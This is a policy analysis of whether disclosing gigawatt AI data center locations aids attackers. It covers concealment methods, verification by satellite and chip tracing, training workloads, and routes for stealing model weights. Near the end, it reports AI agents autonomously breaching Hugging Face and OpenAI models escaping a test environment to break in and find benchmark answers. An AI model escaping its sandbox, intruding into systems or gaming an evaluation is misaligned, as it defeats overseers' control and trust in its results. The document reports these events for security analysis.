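In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues call infrared imaging, which detects heat, particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because the heat from so many chips is difficult to mask. Commercial satellites are only beginning to offer the necessary detail. The Federation of American Scientists left thermal imaging to future research, but noted that the HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which is probably enough to distinguish the parts of a data center. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when a site has started running, which is hard to tell from an ordinary photograph of a finished building. Heat is weaker evidence of what a building is for, since a smelter also gives off a lot of heat.

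*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can find sites as small as about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building stands out. A site of about 1 MW can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or a supermarket, and one of about 100 kW fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

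The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin. It comes from a single data center classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which recognised every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The hit rate also doesn't measure false alarms. Someone searching an entire country might have to check many factories and hospitals that the classifier had flagged by mistake, which may be why the Federation's analyst was much less optimistic about finding sites from scratch. But a gigawatt is a hundred times the threshold, so even a large error in the threshold would not make a gigawatt site easy to miss.

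### Ways of hiding a site

The most detailed work on concealment comes from researchers who study how governments could check compliance with a future AI treaty. They assume that a well-funded, strongly motivated state is hiding the site. An ordinary company would find it harder to hide one, since it needs permits, lenders, suppliers and workers who can talk about where they work.

*Underground.* Data centers already exist in disused mines, old bunkers and caves. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) suggest that a state could pass off the construction as mining and generate the power off the grid. The rock would hide the halls, but the operator would still have to remove the heat. Wasil and colleagues suggest pumping it into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten note that seismic sensors can pick up underground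 activity, but only if somebody places them near a site already under suspicion, and the operator could dampen the vibrations.

Teague and colleagues consider an ordinary industrial building the easiest place to hide a data center, because equipment can arrive in normal shipments and nobody would wonder about staff coming and going. That is convincing for a modest site. 43 percent of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a few towers on a big factory are unremarkable. Thirty-three towers and a gigawatt power supply would be much harder to explain.

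Wasil and colleagues list putting a data center inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring. This may be the best disguise for a gigawatt site, because a large power plant already has heavy electrical equipment, waste heat and often cooling towers. But the new halls would be visible during construction, and the grid operator would notice if the plant delivered a gigawatt less than before.

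*Under the sea.* Here Teague and colleagues did the calculations. They considered a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 150 to 200 MW, in sealed pods on the seabed. How much it warms the surrounding water depends on the amount of heat and the volume of water flowing past:

warming ≈ heat ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × speed of current × width of cluster × depth over which the water mixes)

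If a 200 MW cluster is 100 metres wide and its heat mixes through the sea to a depth of 10 metres, a current of about 0.17 metres per second keeps the warming to 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. The same formula shows that a gigawatt cluster's heat can also be hidden, with either a current of about 0.83 metres per second or the original current and a cluster 500 metres wide.

Building and repairing such a cluster would be much harder to conceal. Only about 20 to 30 ships can lay the heavy power cables it would need, and they normally carry transponders that outsiders can track. The chips also fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, the 730,000 chips in the earlier gigawatt example would have one about every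 four minutes, inside pods that must be hauled up before anyone can open them. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a site underground or in an industrial building.

A developer might try to hide a gigawatt of computing by splitting it among many small sites. Companies can already train one model across several sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagine a state splitting 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers of 5,000 each. Each would draw around 6 MW, below the 10 MW threshold, and they think a state could probably hide it. This is the most serious objection to relying on satellites. But hiding a gigawatt this way would take nearly 170 sites, all of which would have to stay secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a very decentralized network would probably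 involve many accomplices, any of whom might talk.

Chip sales provide another check. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest could also be traced, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is enough for a gigawatt site, so the count alone can't rule out a hidden one, but its owner would have had to gather most of the world's untraced chips in one place.

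Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents are possible, though the upper end would be difficult. Teague and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws at most a fifth of a gigawatt.

### The Stargate video

In April 2026, Iran claimed to have found a data center that was missing from Google Maps. On 3 April, its Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening to destroy Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI and other American firms. According to IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi*, the video zoomed in on a patch of desert with the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes a blurred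 satellite view followed by sharp night-vision footage.

Iran seems to have identified the right location. In September, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter who confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters said this was not publicly known.

The case shows that a gap in Google's map does not protect a site from a hostile state, but not that Google hid anything. Governments can ask Google to blur or remove sensitive information, as Vandermeersch (2026) notes in *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, but Google could also have been using an old image, since construction began only in 2025 and any earlier picture would show empty desert. Either way, other satellites keep photographing the site, and some of their images are free.

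Stargate UAE was already public when Iran located it. The partners had announced the project in May 2025 and, as TechSpot recounts, the public knew who they were, how much power the site would have and that it would be part of a 10-square-mile (26-square-kilometre) campus in Abu Dhabi. Iran had to find one enormous building site in a known emirate, next to an air base that it had its own reasons to watch. It is unclear whether it used satellite images, an informant, help from an ally or some other means. Vandermeersch mentions reports that Russian intelligence, including satellite imagery, helped Iran locate American forces.

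The Emirates are reconsidering the design because of Iran's drone and missile attacks. According to The Straits Times, the full five-gigawatt project, originally planned for one campus, will probably become a network of sites across the country, and officials are considering building some of it underground or inside mountains. Officials say they want to protect it from attack, but smaller, scattered sites would also be harder to find.

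### Who can find a gigawatt site

A capable state can find almost any data center of this size. It can photograph the same ground repeatedly during the year or more of construction, intercept communications, study customs records and recruit insiders. A company that confirms a gigawatt site exists therefore tells such an attacker almost nothing new. The likeliest exception is a site that another government has worked hard to disguise, and that government would not publish the location anyway.

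A research group depends more on leads, which are plentiful in the United States. In November 2025, Epoch AI named five sites there that it expected to pass a gigawatt of facility power during 2026. In a country with little local reporting and no public permits, a group might quickly recognise a gigawatt site once someone mentioned the right province, but take much longer to find it without a tip. Even when a site has been well studied, some facts about it, such as who rents it, may remain unknown.

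A lone attacker would struggle to find an undisclosed site. The Federation of American Scientists quotes prices for commercial images starting at $15 per square kilometre, so a single image of an area 100 kilometres on each side would cost at least $150,000. Free images would show newly cleared land, but not whether it was for a data center or a warehouse. Once researchers or journalists have identified the site, the attacker can look it up for free. Keeping a gigawatt site's existence secret therefore protects a company mainly against its least capable attackers, and only until someone else publishes it.

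## Whether a cluster's size shows that it is used for training

Satellite images can show that a gigawatt site exists, but not what its chips are used for. Belfield infers a site's use from its size, claiming that a one-gigawatt cluster is economical only for a frontier training run. He gives no calculation, so testing the claim means looking at how companies use their chips.

### Why training favors one big site

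The best argument that a large cluster is used for training is that chips training a model must exchange results continually. A slow connection anywhere leaves the rest of the chips idle, according to Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. To avoid this, Microsoft connects all the chips at its Fairwater sites in one network and uses two-storey buildings to keep the cables short, according to its *Infinite scale*.

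A company that only wanted to answer users' questions would have little use for a network of that size, since ten sites of 100 MW could do the work of one gigawatt site. Smaller sites are also easier to connect to the grid. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that American requests to connect 200 MW or more take over 55 months, and that utilities hesitate to build transmission lines for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. A company that builds one large site anyway presumably has a reason to want its chips in one place, and training is the obvious reason.

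This argument was stronger when Belfield made it in January 2025. OpenAI has disclosed the total power of the computers it uses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the total tripled from about 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW during 2024, then roughly tripled again to reach 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. When Belfield was writing, all of OpenAI's computers together would have used about 60 percent of a gigawatt site's power, and more than half of their computing went to research and training, so OpenAI had far too few users to fill such a site.

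### Users can now fill a gigawatt

In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between inference, for about a billion users, and research and development (R&D), which includes training. If that split held at the end of the year, inference used about 0.95 GW. This figure is approximate because the split comes from reported figures for the whole year and OpenAI rounded its power totals. It probably excludes the computers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that these could increase the fleet by up to a quarter.

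OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If its power demand also tripled and the split between training and inference stayed the same, inference alone would need nearly 3 GW, so serving one company's users could take up several gigawatt sites.

They could do so from a long way off. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. From a data center in Texas to a user in New York, about 2,500 kilometres away, Epoch AI calculates a delay of

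2,500 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 12.5 milliseconds

Tokyo is four times as far, so the delay is about 50 milliseconds. Either delay is hard to notice when a model that writes 100 words per second takes ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. Even from the Moon, the delay would be about two seconds.

Some inference does have to run close to its users. Self-driving cars and AI-driven video games may need faster responses, and legal requirements can matter more than latency. Anthropic says that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing in their own region to meet rules on where data may be stored, so it is adding inference capacity in Asia and Europe. Such rules may require a company to serve Germany from Europe, but they do not stop it from serving most of the United States from one campus in Texas.

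Distance therefore gives a company little reason to spread its inference across several sites, and construction costs may give it a reason to concentrate inference at one. Epoch AI suggests that a single 5 GW site might be cheaper to build than five 1 GW sites, partly because the company needs only one set of approvals. Whether the savings outweigh the difficulty of getting that much power in one place will depend on the site.

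A gigawatt site also costs so much that its owner is unlikely to reserve it for training runs. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site should reach 1.2 GW at a cost of $32 billion for construction and computers. If the construction and computers lose value evenly over five years, a simplifying assumption, the site costs about $17.5 million a day before electricity, and a 90-day training run uses up about $1.6 billion of its value. That is consistent with *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which projects one to three billion dollars per model for the leading models of late 2027. But the owner still has the other 275 days of the year, worth $4.8 billion, to use or sell. Belfield himself writes in another paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), that building a frontier cluster typically costs about ten times as much as the training run. At that ratio, buying a cluster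 for training makes sense only if the owner has plenty of other work for it.

### Most research is not the final training run

The owner could start training the next model at once, but AI companies use most of their research computing to test ideas in small experiments, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to the final training runs of models it released. They found shares of 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because they keep chips busier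 than experiments do.

If final training runs still took about 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2025, when R&D took half of its total computing, they would have used 5 percent of the fleet. For a steady fleet of 1.9 GW, that is an average of 95 MW over the year, equivalent to using a full gigawatt for about five weeks.

A company could do all of its final runs at its largest site, so the average for the fleet may understate the share of that site used for them. But the largest site can be a big part of the fleet, which limits the difference. Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, according to an OpenAI memo for investors, and Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle accounted for more than 600 MW of it. Even if Anthropic had served no users, used 10 percent of its R&D computing for final runs, and done them all at New Carlisle, those runs would have taken less than a quarter of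 the site's capacity.

Large training runs do not always fill the cluster. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would use them to train frontier models. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for its Llama 4 Behemoth model, used 32,000. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected the biggest training run two years later to need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and Microsoft's Fairwater site to have twice as many.

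Training has also become harder to distinguish from inference, so a cluster that appears to be serving a model may be helping to train one. Microsoft lists reinforcement learning among the kinds of work that now make up training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the attempts is much the same work as answering users, and it is easier to spread over separate machines than the earlier stages of training.

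A cluster's size is still useful evidence. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs at well over 100 MW and cites projections of 5 GW or more by 2030. No small site could host such a run alone, so an observer can rule out most of the world's data centers. The remaining sites could host a frontier run, but most of them will be running other work on any given day.

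### Colossus 1

Colossus 1 in Memphis is the clearest example of a site whose use changed. xAI built it, reportedly in 122 days, to train its Grok models. Epoch AI estimates that 100,000 chips were running there by September 2024 and another 100,000 by February 2025. Kryś and colleagues use Grok 3 as their example of training in a single place.

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take over all the capacity of Colossus 1, more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month. It said this would directly improve capacity for subscribers to Claude, its AI model. On the same day it doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for most paying customers, and raised the limits for developers who use its most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* reported that Anthropic had been struggling to meet demand.

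The announcement is good evidence that Anthropic wanted the site for inference, but it does not prove that Anthropic uses it only for that. The new limits took effect before all the chips were available, so Anthropic must have met some of the extra demand from other sites. Anthropic could also serve more users from Memphis, which would free chips at other sites for training.

SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, could spare Colossus 1 for two reasons. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. In Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook says that Colossus 1 had capacity that "Grok's user base never grew into." His remark implies that even a site known for training had capacity to serve users from early on.

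After May 2026, anyone who inferred Colossus 1's use from its size and history would have been wrong about which company was using it and probably about the task too. The buildings and cooling equipment would have looked the same as before. But at about 300 MW, the site is too small to be a counterexample to a claim about gigawatt clusters.

Colossus 2 is a more direct test, since it has passed a gigawatt. Anthropic rents part of it too, and pays a combined $1.25 billion a month for its share of the two sites. SpaceX has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026, for $920 million a month, and has a smaller deal with a startup called Reflection AI. At these prices, an owner can earn a lot from a huge cluster without training anything on it. The tenants may be training models there, but an outsider would then have to work out whose models they were.

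A site's original purpose is fairly easy to establish, because the network, the choice of chips and the publicity at the opening all leave a record. But its use can change when the company signs a contract or reassigns the chips. Microsoft says it designed the Fairwater sites to train frontier models but also to switch between kinds of work, including inference. Any statement about which training run is at which site will therefore go out of date, sometimes within weeks.

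Musk's comment about Colossus 2 somewhat supports Belfield's prediction that the location of training will become obvious. The public learned where SpaceXAI was training because Musk mentioned it in passing. The size of the two sites could not have shown when the training moved.

### Training across several sites

One training run can also use more than one site. The usual method is data parallelism, in which several copies of the model train at once:

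1. Each site holds a complete copy of the model.
2. The sites divide the next batch of training data among themselves.
3. Each site calculates how its share of the data should change the weights.
4. The sites send each other these changes and combine them.
5. Every site makes the same combined change to its copy. The copies are now identical again, and the sites start on the next batch.

The fourth step is the difficult one over long distances, because no site can continue until the exchange is complete. Epoch AI modelled a hypothetical 10 GW training run split among 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each batch would take about five seconds to process. A signal would cross the network in only 24 milliseconds, and with enough fibre the whole exchange would take about 220 milliseconds, less than 5 percent of the processing time. This would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The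 fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

This is a theoretical calculation, and each link in it would carry 30 times as much data as a major transatlantic cable. Sites can communicate much less if they train separately for many steps before combining their results, often by a factor of as much as 500 according to Kryś and colleagues. A group of contributors used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, across three continents, synchronising only once every 38 minutes over the ordinary internet. Models trained this way have so far been small and have done worse on tests than other models of their size.

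Leading companies already train models across several data centers, though they rarely reveal how far apart these are. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples and note that the distances are not public. Sani, Cao and colleagues (2026) write in *FoMoE* that Gemini 2.5 was trained across connected data centers, while Epoch AI says that Google split the run among nearby buildings. If those buildings were within a few kilometres of each other, Epoch's database might count them as a single data center, and one address would be enough to say where Gemini 2.5 was trained.

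Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are several states apart, so no single address covers both. A dedicated fibre network links them, and Microsoft intends to add more sites. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, describes "a network of sites supporting that one job." However, Microsoft was announcing what the network can do and did not name a model it had trained this way.

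Experts disagree about how common training across several sites will become. Epoch AI's best guess in late 2025 was that most frontier runs would stay at single sites for another two years, because sites were growing fast enough and long links add complexity and more points of failure. Russinovich says that shortages of land and power have already made it necessary to spread the work. Shah and Blier (2026), in *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, say that training across several data centers is becoming more common. They have a stake in the idea, because they work for a foundation associated with a long-distance network of the kind they propose to use.

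The "location" of a run like this is a list of sites and the links between them. Belfield allows for this in his proposal by asking for the location of the "cluster(s)". A regulator needs the complete list to check the declared amount of computing, but a thief may need only one site, because with ordinary data parallelism every site has all the weights. Sani and colleagues have designed a system in which each site holds only part of the model, but they did so to save memory and communication, and they have trained only fairly small models with it. If a company names one of its three sites, its critics may have too little information to check its claims, even though an attacker has enough.

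### What outsiders know about tenants and workloads

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. Knowing who owns the machine may not help much either. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google owns a great deal, but about half of its AI computing in 2025 went to its cloud business, and Epoch AI can say only that Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, probably used between a third and two thirds of the total.

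Tenants of the very largest sites, such as Anthropic at New Carlisle, are easier to identify. The tenant of Amazon's large site in Mississippi is less certain, but at least one industry analyst claims that the site is also for Anthropic, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably the only user.

Financial documents can also reveal a data center's tenants. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported that two unnamed customers brought in 45 and 20 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI concluded that they were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Contracts worth billions tend to show up in such documents, particularly when one of the parties is publicly traded. The documents show who is paying, but often not for which building.

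There is almost no comparable public information about workloads, and investors don't need to know details such as the week a training run starts. Microsoft says that its network of Fairwater sites supports OpenAI, Microsoft's own Superintelligence Team and its Copilot products, but it doesn't say which of them uses which site, or for what.

Electricity use might help indicate whether a cluster is used for training. Epoch AI notes that power demand is fairly predictable during training and fluctuates far more during inference and research. Microsoft says that very large jobs make a site's demand swing enough to worry grid operators. Someone with detailed readings from the utility might be able to guess what kind of work a site was doing, though not which model it was for. Microsoft smooths out the swings by using batteries or other storage on the site, limiting the chips, and giving them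 extra work in quiet moments. It does this to protect the grid, but the smoothing would also make such guesses harder.

Outsiders can therefore often find out which company uses a gigawatt site, at least in the United States. They usually can't tell which training run is happening there, or when one takes place, unless someone at the company tells them.

### Naming one site out of eight

A simple calculation shows how much an attacker learns from an announcement. Suppose a company uses eight large sites and outsiders consider each equally likely to host its next training run. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Eight possibilities take three such questions:

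log₂ 8 = 3 bits

Naming the site removes all three bits. An attacker who had to guess would pick the right site with a probability of 1/8.

If the run spans three of the eight sites, there are 56 possible sets of three, so the uncertainty about the full list rises to log₂ 56 ≈ 5.8 bits. But the attacker is better off, because a random guess now has a 3/8 chance of hitting one of the three. If any copy of the weights will do, the attacker needs to know only one of the three sites, and naming one removes just log₂ (8/3) ≈ 1.4 bits of uncertainty. The 5.8-bit figure therefore overstates the danger of publishing the full list, since most of those bits concern sites that the attacker doesn't have to find.

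The number of sites an attacker can try matters even more. Assume, as an invented figure, that an attacker who tries a site in the run has a 2 percent chance of success, and that reaching a second one adds nothing. The added risk is then 2 percent times the chance that the attacker would have missed the run without the announcement:

| Sites the attacker can try | Chance of reaching a run at one site | Added risk (percentage points) | Chance of reaching a run at three sites | Added risk (percentage points) |
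|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 1.75 | 37.5% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.50 | 64.3% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.00 | 92.9% | 0.14 |
| 8 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The announcement gives an attacker three bits of new information, but these do not affect the outcome if the attacker can try all eight sites.

That figure of zero assumes that attempts use none of the attacker's resources and never alert the company. Suppose each attempt on a wrong site has a 10 percent chance of alerting the company, which then shuts the attacker out everywhere. If the run is at one site, an attacker who tries the eight sites in random order has about a 71 percent chance of getting to the right one undetected. The announcement raises this to 100 percent and adds about 0.6 percentage points to the risk. If the run is at three sites, the announcement adds about 0.2 points. The secret is therefore worth keeping partly because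 the company can notice failed intrusions.

The eight sites will rarely be equally likely to be the training site. If one is much larger than the rest, an attacker might give it a probability of one half and divide the other half among the remaining seven. The uncertainty then falls from 3 bits to about 2.4. For an attacker with a single try, the added risk falls from 1.75 percentage points to 1, because guessing the largest site is now right half the time. Belfield's argument holds only if the probability for the largest site is close to one, which it might be for a company with a single gigawatt site and no tenants.

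## What knowing the location gives a cyberattacker

How much a published location helps a cyberattacker depends on how they plan to get in. An intruder can reach a computer through a network address and an account without knowing where it is. An engineer starting a training job from an office picks the cluster from a list on a screen, and someone who has taken over the engineer's account can do the same. Other attacks require somebody to approach the building, or at least to know which building it is.

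### Which routes need the location

RAND sorted its 38 methods of stealing weights into nine categories. Four are mainly remote intrusion: running unauthorized code, using other people's credentials, defeating the access control system, and bypassing it. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as using a model's answers to imitate it. The remaining four are eavesdropping and other difficult ways of reaching data, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and "human intelligence", which includes bribing staff and placing a spy among job applicants.

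RAND considered only theft, so it left out building controls and the power grid. It also did not ask which methods require knowing the location. The answers below are inferences from how each route works. They use the four levels of detail: (1) that a site exists, (2) which company uses it, (3) which training run is there and when, and (4) its layout, suppliers and defences.

| Route | Is the location needed? | Most useful detail | Is it already public? | Main harm | Likely attackers |
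|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials and remote intrusion | No | Levels 2 and 3 | User often, dates rarely | Theft, tampering | Criminals and states |
| Software suppliers | No | Level 4 (products used) | Partly | Theft, tampering | Criminals and states |
| Hardware suppliers | Often | Level 4 (suppliers, deliveries) | Partly | Theft, tampering, disruption | Mostly states |
| Insiders at the AI company | No | They already have it | Irrelevant | Theft, tampering | Employees, spies, states |
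| Staff and contractors at the site | Yes | Levels 2 and 3 | User often, run rarely | Disruption, some theft | Spies, states |
| Building control systems | Usually | Level 4 | Partly | Disruption | Capable criminals, states |
| Local power grid | Yes | Level 1 | Usually | Disruption | Mostly states |
| Devices placed near the site | Yes | Levels 3 and 4 | Site usually, the rest rarely | Theft | Mostly states |

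The attack methods available to the most attackers depend least on knowing the location. Criminals can buy stolen passwords or exploit an unpatched program from anywhere. Methods that require being close to the site mostly suit states, which can find a gigawatt data center without help. Publishing the location should most help attackers between these two groups, who could recruit a technician or cut off a site's power but lack the staff to work out which site matters. RAND's third class of attacker includes some who might fit this description, such as industrial spies and well-funded terrorist groups.

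### Remote intrusion

A thief may not need to enter the training cluster, because copies of the weights may be kept in less guarded places. RAND listed five settings in which a company has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, serving the public, and running the model on another organisation's machines. It also listed less secure copies of sensitive data as one way around a company's main defences. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, said that some weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops, though she expected companies to stop this.

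In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI companies were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3 on RAND's security scale, with a few starting on SL4 and some well below. The companies do not publish their levels. If the estimate was roughly right, a well-organised criminal group had a real chance of breaching many of them, whether or not it knew where they trained their models.

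The cluster matters more for tampering, because tampering has to affect a particular training run. But engineers prepare the training data and write the code elsewhere, and an intruder could alter either before it reaches the site.

The training dates are probably more useful to a remote attacker than the address. Some attackers know of a software flaw that its maker hasn't discovered. Using the flaw risks revealing it, which gives them another reason to wait until the end of a training run. But an intruder who is already inside the company's network can probably read the schedule there. The announcement is most useful to someone who has a way in and is waiting for the right moment to use it.

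An attacker who breaks in must still copy the weights out, and knowing the address does little to help with that. RAND describes the weights of frontier models as reaching terabytes. At 100 megabits per second, copying two terabytes takes about 44 hours, during which the company might notice. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size. Someone could steal an idea for a better algorithm by remembering it, which isn't possible with terabytes of weights.

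### Suppliers and staff

A software supplier usually sends the same product to all its customers, so an attacker who corrupts that product reaches many companies at once without knowing where their machines are. Location matters more when the attacker wants to reach one particular cluster through its hardware. IAPS warns that an attacker could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. The attacker would want to know which supplier is shipping what to which site, and when.

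An attacker who targets hardware benefits most from learning the location early, because most equipment arrives during construction. If a company names the site only when training starts, the attacker is left mainly with replacement parts. Planning documents and contractors' publicity come out during construction, so they may help this attacker more than the company's later announcement. RAND's benchmark for SL3 already includes monitoring and securing the company's whole supply chain, including air conditioners.

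The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The insiders with the best access to weights and code work for the AI company, usually far from the cluster. Thiergart considers it extremely hard to get leading engineers to move near the data center. She gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Insiders like this learn nothing new when the company publishes where it trains.

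An outsider who wants to bribe or place somebody at the site does need to know which site it is. Guards, electricians and the technicians who replace failed chips are often contractors, and the firms that employ them advertise jobs by town. A technician without an account that can read the weights could still damage equipment or let someone in. Level 3 has some value to this attacker, because recruiting a person takes months and the effort is wasted if the training run is in another state.

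### Building controls, power and nearby devices

Cooling and power are the obvious targets for an attacker who only wants to stop a training run. According to Brookings, losing key components such as cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Operators control much of this equipment by computer, so an attacker might reach it over a network. The attacker would then need to know which controllers belong to the right building. The operator's name and the address would help with that, but details of the equipment (level 4) would help much more.

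An attacker most clearly needs the location to attack the grid, because they have to choose a utility or substation. That information is usually already public for a gigawatt site. On-site generation or backup power would reduce the attack's effect. Cutting power to a region would also affect everyone else there, so an attacker who hopes to stay unnoticed is unlikely to choose this method.

Knowing the dates of a training run matters less for disruption than one might expect. The 1.2 GW site in the earlier example loses about $17.5 million of its value per day, so three idle days waste over $50 million whether or not the chips were training a model. If the run's saved progress survives, the company can resume from the last save. An attacker who wants to cost the company money can therefore strike at any time, but one who wants to delay a particular model, as a rival state might, needs level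 3.

Theft using devices placed near the site is the only kind for which an outsider must know exactly where the machines are. IAPS describes "side-channel" attacks, which infer secrets such as encryption keys from hardware's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against them. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible such attacks are. RAND included protection against the simplest kinds in SL4, the security level meant to stop standard operations by leading states. SL4 also bans devices near the machines that store the weights. A campus can have many buildings, so an attacker would also want to know which one to approach. This is a good reason to keep the layout secret but a weak reason to deny that the campus exists.

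### How attackers got in during 2025 and 2026

Eight intrusions that made the news between August 2025 and November 2026 give some idea of what attackers do in practice. They affected AI companies, cloud services and a data center operator. The list is not complete.

Half of the incidents began with another company's product or systems. In August 2025, attackers took data from Cloudflare, which handles about 20 percent of the world's internet traffic, through an app connected to its sales software, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Cloudflare Hack* (2025). In November 2025, attackers broke into Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed how developers used OpenAI's platform. The exposed data included users' names, email addresses and approximate locations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties*. OpenAI said it had found no effect on systems outside Mixpanel.

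A third case shows how many organisations one supplier's mistake can affect. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that passes requests to more than 100 AI models. In March 2026 it automatically downloaded a corrupted version of a security scanner it used. 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* reports that the attackers collected credentials, including keys to cloud services and AI providers, from more than 2,500 organisations, AWS among them. Some of the keys still worked almost five months later. Such a key gives access to an account regardless of where the chips behind it are.

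Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, accounts for two of the eight. In early October 2026, it reported that someone had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Fireworks later found that the intrusion had exposed some customers' datasets and incomplete models, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. The second intrusion came on 23 and 24 October through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the intruders reached tens of thousands of files. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised data.

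Of these cases, the Fireworks theft is the closest to what worries RAND, although the company mostly serves open models, whose original weights anyone can download. The stolen weights may have been customers' own versions of those models. Fireworks also said the evidence pointed to "LLMjacking", in which intruders use AI models or chips at someone else's expense. Such intruders will use any machine they can get into, so they have no reason to prefer one location to another.

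In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, through a flaw in its data-processing system. They then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Платформа Hugging Face зазнала кібератаки, повністю керованої автономними AI-агентами*). Monroy (2026), in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, recounts OpenAI's disclosure that several of its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken in to look for the answers to a benchmark.

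Another software flaw let intruders into Cloud One, a platform the US Air Force runs on cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. The intruders reached the software administrators use to manage the platform. Head Topics' *Hackers breach Air Force Cloud One platform, prompting Cyber Command investigation*, a repost of a Reuters story, says the breach happened in early 2026 and staff found it only much later, while upgrading the system.

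The eighth case is CyrusOne, which operates some 50 American data centers and has customers including Microsoft and Meta. In August 2026 the criminal group ShinyHunters demanded $13 million not to release what it had stolen. TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider* reports that the group claimed to have floor plans, electrical diagrams, records of who had used which badge, inventories of physical keys, and contracts with tenants. Nearly all of this is level 4 information, and the contracts could also show which company uses which building.

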